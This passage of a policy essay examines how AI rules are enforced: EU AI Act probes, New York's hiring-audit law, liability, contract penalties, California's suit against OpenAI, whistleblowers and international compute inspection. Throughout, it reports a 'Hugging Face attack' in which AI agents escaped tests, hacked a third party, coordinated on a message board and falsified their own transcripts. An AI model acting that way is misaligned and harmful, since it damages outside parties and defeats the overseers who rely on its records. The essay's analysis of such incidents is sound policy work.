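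In early November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests, including how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company or restricted their models.

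The Commission may struggle to show that the companies broke the Act, which exempts some research activities. The Hugging Face attack, for example, began in an internal test. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the law covers such incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat these incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research.

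The European Commission also has trouble finding out about incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Commission is building its own test environments and that 60 independent experts advise it and the national authorities. Campaign groups and researchers wrote to EU leaders, saying this work should include checking developers' claims about computing use and test results. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises their concern that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

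### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how little a rule achieves when hardly anyone checks compliance. The law, enforced since July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen job applicants. Employers must have an independent auditor test the software for bias by sex, race and ethnicity every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The fine is up to $500 for a first breach and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use without a valid audit counts as a separate breach.

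An employer that skipped the audit for a year could therefore owe about $546,000. If an audit cost $50,000, a one-in-ten chance of owing that much would be enough to make the employer buy one.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its software does so and need not publish that decision, so someone who finds no audit report on a website cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt.

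An audit by New York State's comptroller in December 2025 found that New York City was doing little to investigate companies' use of hiring software. The department in charge relied mainly on complaints and received two in the first two years. Few applicants know when software has rejected them, so few complain. The auditors also made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the right department.

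The department had also reviewed 32 employers itself and found one breach. The state auditors found at least 17 potential breaches among the same 32. If all 17 were real, the department was catching roughly one in 17 even among employers it reviewed. At that rate, the expected fine would be about $32,000, less than the assumed $50,000 cost of an audit. For the many employers the department never reviewed, the expected fine was close to zero.

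Publishing an audit can also be risky for an honest employer. If the results show that software rejects more women than men, rejected applicants can cite them in a discrimination claim. Unless a city looks for missing audits, employers that comply may face more legal risk than those that don't.

### Refusing a licence

Licensing can reduce the need to catch companies after they break the rules. A developer that must get approval before selling a model earns nothing from it while waiting, so the regulator doesn't have to calculate a fine large enough to cancel the gain. But a company can still secretly train or use a model internally, and officials would have to discover this like any other breach.

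Officials may hesitate to withdraw a company's licence because the penalty is so severe. In 2002 an American jury convicted Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron. The firm gave up auditing public companies and collapsed, and thousands of employees who had nothing to do with Enron lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. That year KPMG, another of the five, admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters, but prosecutors let it pay $456 million and avoid a trial. Many observers thought prosecutors did not want to lose another large auditor.

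An AI regulator would face a similar problem if hospitals and banks depended on one of a few developers. It could make the threat more believable by refusing to license that developer's next model while leaving the current one in use, unless the current one was dangerous.

### Liability and insurance

Several American proposals would make developers pay for the harm they cause, which has the advantage that the penalty rises with the damage. Kornbluh reports that the bill outlined by Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy would make developers liable for reasonably foreseeable injuries, and that Senator Kelly would hold companies liable if they knowingly hid serious risks. Kornbluh suggests that courts could also treat a breach of safety rules as evidence of negligence.

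The limit on what a company can pay also weakens its reason to be careful. Suppose a developer with $10 billion could spend $100 million to cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The spending would save the public $500 million on average. But the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so the spending would cut its own expected loss by only $50 million, and it has no financial reason to spend the money. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof".

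Compulsory insurance could correct this. If the developer had to buy cover for the full $100 billion, the insurer would have a reason to inspect its safeguards and charge less when they improved. But insurers may not want the business. Bauer notes that in January 2026 some insurers began to exclude generative AI from their policies. American nuclear operators must have insurance and contribute to a shared pool, but even with more than 90 reactors, the total cover is only about $16 billion per accident. A handful of AI developers would find it hard to share a much larger risk.

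Victims also have to prove what went wrong. The Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in February 2025, but EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put a revised product liability law into effect. According to Bauer, the law provides for disclosure of evidence and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. It compensates only individuals, so a company such as Hugging Face would need another legal basis for a claim.

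### How high can a contractual penalty go?

Customers can also write penalties into their contracts. Bauer argues that until the AI Act's oversight duties apply, contracts are the main way to establish whether the people behind an AI service can catch its mistakes. Any provider can say it has competent reviewers, but a promise to pay a large sum when the service fails is more convincing because it costs the provider much more if its reviewers are bad.

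In Bauer's model, the promised penalty must be large enough for the customer to break even on average. If a failure would cost the customer $100,000 but the customer can prove only half of failures, the penalty must be at least $200,000. In general, it must be at least 1/θ times the loss, where θ is the chance of proving a failure. Checking the work with a tool built on the same AI model makes failures harder to prove, because both systems may make the same mistake. If θ fell to 0.4, the penalty would have to be at least 2.5 times the loss.

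The penalty cannot exceed what the provider can pay, from its own capital or insurance, or what a court will enforce. English courts will enforce a penalty larger than the loss unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge on a driver who overstayed in a free car park, because the operator had a legitimate interest in managing the spaces. Bauer assumes that maintaining capable human reviewers could be such an interest.

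But customers will not pay for capable reviewers unless a contract can show that the reviewers exist, and it can show this only if courts will enforce a large enough penalty. If nobody pays for capable reviewers, courts see no interest for the penalty to protect. The size of the penalty that courts will enforce therefore depends partly on what everyone expects them to enforce.

Suppose courts enforce four times the loss when they recognise the interest and only the loss otherwise. If everyone expects only compensation, no contract can prove that the reviewers are capable, and courts award only compensation. If everyone expects an average of 3.7 times the loss, and 90% of contracts work at that level, courts enforce an average of 1 + 3 × 0.9 = 3.7 times the loss. Both outcomes sustain themselves because the awards match what everyone expects. Bauer puts the tipping point between them at 1.77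 times the loss for England. If insurers withdrew enough cover for long enough, the market could fall below that point, and restoring the cover later would not by itself bring the higher penalties back.

These figures come from legal sources and Bauer's earlier work, not from data on how courts have treated AI contracts. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised human oversight as a legitimate interest. A computer has checked part of the mathematics, but this cannot show that judges behave as the model assumes. The result also applies only in some cases. In the model, American and Austrian law allow only the compensation outcome, and the problem does not arise when customers can verify the work with certainty. Customers might also avoid the rule on penalties by drafting the contract differently, for example making part of the fee payable only if the work proves sound.

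Even a generous penalty in a contract protects only the customer. If a supplier's credit scores were wrong, a bank could recover money from the supplier, but the applicants it refused would get nothing under the contract.

### Prison for executives

A company can pay a fine out of its shareholders' money, but an executive has to serve a prison sentence personally. Criminal penalties might therefore deter people at a company too rich to worry about fines.

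Prosecutors have to prove what a particular person knew, which is hard in a large organisation. After a series of accounting scandals, Congress passed a law in 2002 that made chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts, with up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying false ones. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive tried under it. Five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to crimes connected with fraud at the company, but a jury acquitted him in 2005. Proving knowledge might be harder still at OpenAI, which says the leaders handling the July crash did not know about the agents' message board.

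The threat of prison could also encourage managers to avoid written warnings and leave engineers to take the blame. A narrower offence would reduce this risk. The law could require a chief executive to certify that the company had tested its shutdown controls, and punish her if she knew the certificate was false. Federal penalties would still depend partly on the president, who can pardon federal crimes but not offences under state law. Kornbluh reports that in November 2026 President Trump called a pardon for Nvidia's chief executive "always an option".

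### California's suit against OpenAI

State attorneys general can go to court even if federal officials decline to act. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he called the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Bonta said it was one of 80 known incidents, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

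The suit claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance by putting the public at risk, and that it broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about its safety measures. Both areas of law are broad, and neither specifies how securely a developer must isolate a test. A judge would have to decide that after the event, and OpenAI can argue that it had no clear rule to follow. The claim about misleading statements may be easier to prove, because a court can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did.

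OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards. The state disputes that the company has been open. In its complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the state alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. No court has ruled on the allegations.

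California wants OpenAI to pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person a company deceived, and with a million deceived users the maximum would be $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from its risky practices, though it may be hard to show how much OpenAI earned from an internal test.

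A court order could matter more than the money. California wants the judge to order OpenAI to monitor its agents and test them in secure environments. Such an order could be more precise than the general law, and a company that disobeyed it would be in contempt of court. The judge would need expert help to write the order and check compliance, and the case may take years.

At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in the November elections. Some of the new attorneys general may bring their own cases. But attorneys general are mostly elected politicians, who may prefer to sue famous companies rather than dangerous ones, and fifty of them could ask judges for conflicting safeguards.

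Suits by citizens would reduce the dependence on officials, but in federal court a plaintiff must show a concrete injury. Someone who lives beside a polluted river can often show one, but someone who only fears that an AI model will cause a catastrophe usually can't. Citizens' suits would therefore work better after harm than before it.

### Protecting whistleblowers

Employees often know about a breach long before a regulator does, so protecting those who report one raises the chance of detection. The EU's AI Office has opened a confidential channel for such reports. CalMatters reports that the California governor's expert panel recommended extending existing protection to contractors and former employees.

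Legal protection may not make up for what an employee stands to lose. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists revealed it, and said it had never carried it out. Even without such agreements, employees whose wealth is mostly in company shares have a reason to keep quiet about anything that would lower the share price.

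A reward for whistleblowers could help balance this. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. At those rates, a whistleblower would receive about $14 million to $41 million of a $138 million fine. Rewards also attract weak or malicious claims, so the regulator would need enough staff to sort through them.

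Whistleblowers can report only what they know, so they could not have helped while OpenAI was unaware of its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack.

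## Could one body oversee AI in every country?

A government can punish a developer only if the developer has staff, property or customers within its reach. A company that dislikes one country's rules may be able to train its next model in another, or rent chips there over the internet. Published weights move across borders even more easily. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing has been courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. An American licensing agency could refuse to approve a model, but it would struggle to stop Americans from downloading a similar one published by a Chinese company.

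Moving abroad is harder than this suggests, because few countries have the chips and electricity that the largest models need. President Trump has also announced penalties for American companies that try to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Fear of rivals is probably a bigger obstacle to strict national rules than the risk that companies will leave.

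### Why rivals find restraint hard

Suppose two rival countries each decide whether to restrain their developers or let them race. The table shows the outcomes for one country, scored from 0 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | The rival restrains its developers | The rival lets them race |
|---|---|---|
| We restrain ours | 3 | 0 |
| We let ours race | 4 | 1 |

Racing scores higher whatever the rival does, so both countries race and get 1, though both would prefer 3.

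Inspections could change this. Let *q* be the chance that the rival discovers a secret race and starts racing too. Cheating is then worth *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 4, or 4 − 3*q*, so keeping an agreement is better if *q* is above one third. Trade penalties would also help by reducing the gain from cheating. Scientific evidence might help too, if it convinced leaders that the winner of a race could lose control of its own model. Racing alone might then be worth only 2, and each country would prefer restraint as long as it trusted the other to do the same.

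The scores are invented, but they help explain why proposals for an international body differ so much. Some of the proposed bodies would supply evidence, some would send inspectors, and others would threaten a country's trade.

| | Scientific panel | Inspectorate | Certification of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | The UN's climate panel | International Atomic Energy Agency | Civil aviation |
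| What it examines | Published research | Sites and materials | National regulators |
| What it can compel | Nothing | Access and records, from states that have agreed to inspection | Reforms, through the threat of lost trade |
| If a state refuses | It publishes its report anyway | It can tell the UN Security Council | Other members restrict trade |

### A panel that reports

The UN already has the first of these. Its General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, a year after member states proposed them, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. The United States was one of two countries that voted against appointing them in February 2026. Their mandate is to advance scientific understanding of AI and inform UN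 deliberations, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. The mandate covers only non-military AI.

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. The report said that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Any such body faces this difficulty. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) gives the panel's summary.

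The panel's next publication, on 21 September, covered the Hugging Face attack. The panel explained that making an agent more capable would not stop it from pursuing a goal nobody gave it, because better planning makes it more effective at pursuing that goal. It found that network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response had all failed, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. The panel has no right to enter a laboratory, and its counts of agents and messages match METR's, so it presumably relied on what others had published.

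A shared account is still useful if neither Washington nor Beijing wrote it. Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels must balance scientists' freedom from political influence against governments' need for politically realistic advice. Company influence is also a worry because one member of the UN panel, Joelle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind.

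Climate policy suggests that evidence by itself has a limited effect. The UN's climate panel issued its first report in 1990, and governments agreed on a climate convention two years later. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half.

### Could inspectors count chips the way they count uranium?

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, wants a body with more power and has compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors weigh and sample it, seal containers, install cameras and compare the results with the country's accounts. They aim to detect if 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235,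 goes missing, because either could be enough for a bomb.

The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. The FRONTIER Act would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A developer would need about 29,000 H100s to reach the threshold in 100 days. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw roughly 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites and power companies. Few companies make such chips, so inspectors could start from sales records and serial numbers.

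| | Nuclear inspection | AI inspection |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Chips, data centres and training runs |
| How they recognise forbidden use | Enrichment leaves physical traces | They need records, because the same chips can forecast the weather or train a banned model |
| What they could miss | An undeclared plant | Smuggled chips, a run split between sites, or one that needs fewer chips |
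| What a cheat can copy | A bomb's design, but not its material | The finished model |

These gaps could be large. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China the year before, with a median estimate of 140,000. Better methods also reduce the number of chips developers need. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that continued for two years, about 3,600 H100s could do the work of 29,000. Someone who stole a trained model's weights would not need a training run.

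Lowering the threshold would make inspection far more intrusive. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, would require monitoring any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). Many universities have that much computing power.

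Researchers have suggested ways to check how chips are used. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would give a record of the whole run to inspectors, who would repeat randomly chosen parts of it and check whether the results matched the snapshots. If 5% of the parts concealed forbidden training, checking 60 random parts would expose at least one of them about 95% of the time. But inspectors can only sample chips they know about.

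*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) identifies six methods that would back each other up, so a cheating state would have to defeat several at once. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. The methods are meant for projects that use thousands of advanced chips, though, and many of the technologies still need to be built or seriously tested.

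AI inspectors could face a problem that nuclear inspectors don't have. In the Hugging Face attack, some of the agents falsified parts of their own transcripts, so even a government that was trying to be honest could give inspectors false records. States may also distrust the monitoring equipment. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Chinese officials would probably be just as suspicious of an American chip that reported to foreign inspectors.

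Nuclear inspection has sometimes failed. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret enrichment programme, partly at a site they regularly visited. The IAEA then drew up stronger inspection powers, which each country can accept or decline. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council, but the United States and China can each veto a penalty there, so an AI inspectorate that relied on the Council could not punish either of the countries that matter most in AI.

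### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a different approach in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). A new International AI Organization would certify countries, and each country would remain responsible for its own companies. The scheme might work as follows:

1. Member states agree on a minimum standard for national oversight, such as outside testing of the most capable models and a power to stop them.
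2. Each country writes the standard into law and enforces it.
3. The organisation's auditors examine the national regulator. They read its laws, check its staffing and review a sample of its decisions.
4. A country that fails gets time to correct the faults.
5. If it doesn't correct them, it loses its certificate. Members then refuse goods and services that depend on its AI, and stop selling it specialised chips. A member that keeps trading with it could lose its own certificate.

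Aviation works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits national regulators, but it cannot ground an airline. Individual countries impose the penalties. In May 2021 America's FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating because the Mexican regulator fell short of the international standard. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. Mexico changed its aviation law, and the FAA restored its rating in September 2023.

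Auditing a regulator doesn't require access to a company's weights, so it is easier for states to accept than Shavit's snapshots. But the penalty would affect countries very unequally. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in annual sales and could save $500 million a year by ignoring the standard. Losing its sales in certified countries would cost it $6 billion if they made up 60% of the total, but only $300 million, less than it saved, if they made up 3%. So the threat would be weakest against the United States and China, whose developers have huge home markets.

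Some AI would also get past a trade barrier. A customs officer cannot tell whether a car's engineers used an uncertified model, and people can download a model's published weights directly, without an importer.

Regulators who trust each other's approvals can also spread each other's mistakes. Most countries relied on the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, two days before the United States did. A certification treaty for AI should let any member suspend a model from a certified country in the same way.

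### What governments have agreed so far

No government has accepted foreign inspection of its AI companies. The most direct proposal is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September with the signatures of 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission. It urges UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain thresholds of ability. It does not create the institution or name the thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories.

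Britain and France signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November, along with seven other governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither the United States nor China signed it. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories will work on common evaluations and share information about serious incidents. Developers promised to set up ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. That promise would have covered the main model in the Hugging Face attack, but the declaration sets no penalty for breaking it.

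Those two countries have been talking separately, and held their first AI dialogue in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 and 26 September both governments announced further talks and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The quoted wording does not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but a government can only pass on what it knows, and even OpenAI did not realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until about a week after the break-in began.

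Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent later said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

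The next dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. As of early December, neither government seems to have confirmed that it took place or published an outcome. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

| Government | Stated view of international limits |
|---|---|
| United States | Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", but said on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", without giving details |
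| China | Xi wants the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control; he has not publicly offered inspections |
| Finland and Norway | They want states to explore an institution that can set standards and enable verification |
| Britain, France and Japan | They signed the Paris commitments on evaluation and incident reporting |

The United States and China remain rivals even as they talk. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Chinese ministries objected (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The rules make it harder for Chinese companies to rent computing power abroad, but they may make Beijing less willing to let outsiders count its chips.

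Influential Chinese experts also oppose a general slowdown. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee, would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs an AI strategy institute, suggested safety standards and mandatory incident reports like those in aviation. Gao's proposal resembles part of Representative Khanna's bill, so China and the United States might agree more easily to ban a few abilities than to cap computing power.

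### Sovereignty, domination and delay

Trump's complaint about "globalist regulation" is partly about sovereignty. Foreign inspectors in an American laboratory might learn trade or military secrets, and foreign governments might vote to restrict an American product. Certification largely avoids the risk to secrets by auditing a country's regulator instead of its laboratories. Countries have accepted such audits in civil aviation without opening their air forces to inspection. Civilian and military uses would be harder to separate in AI, because a bank and an army can use the same model.

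Smaller countries have the opposite worry, that powerful states will write the rules and exempt themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while the rest accept inspections, and the agency that penalised Mexico's airlines was American. An international body could reduce this danger by auditing every member against one standard and giving small states a vote. It could also offer them something in return, as the IAEA does when it helps countries use nuclear technology to treat cancer. Votes would not change who owns the chips, but small countries might still prefer a body in which they have some influence to rules made entirely in Washington and Beijing.

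Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wants governments to enforce existing EU law and laws against hacking instead, and to threaten executives with prison, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. The history of aviation supports his concern about delay, since countries founded the aviation organisation's predecessor in 1945 but regular compulsory safety audits began only in 1999.

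Governments can enforce existing laws while they negotiate, though, and a small group can move faster than the whole UN. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN but is open to other arrangements, while Støre has looked to the G7 and G20 (DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman*). The G7 created a similar body in 1989, the Financial Action Task Force, to combat money laundering, and it issued forty recommendations within a year. The task force has no treaty, but banks are wary of business from countries on its blacklist, which gives governments a strong reason to reform. However, its founders were mostly American allies, and China did not join until 2007.
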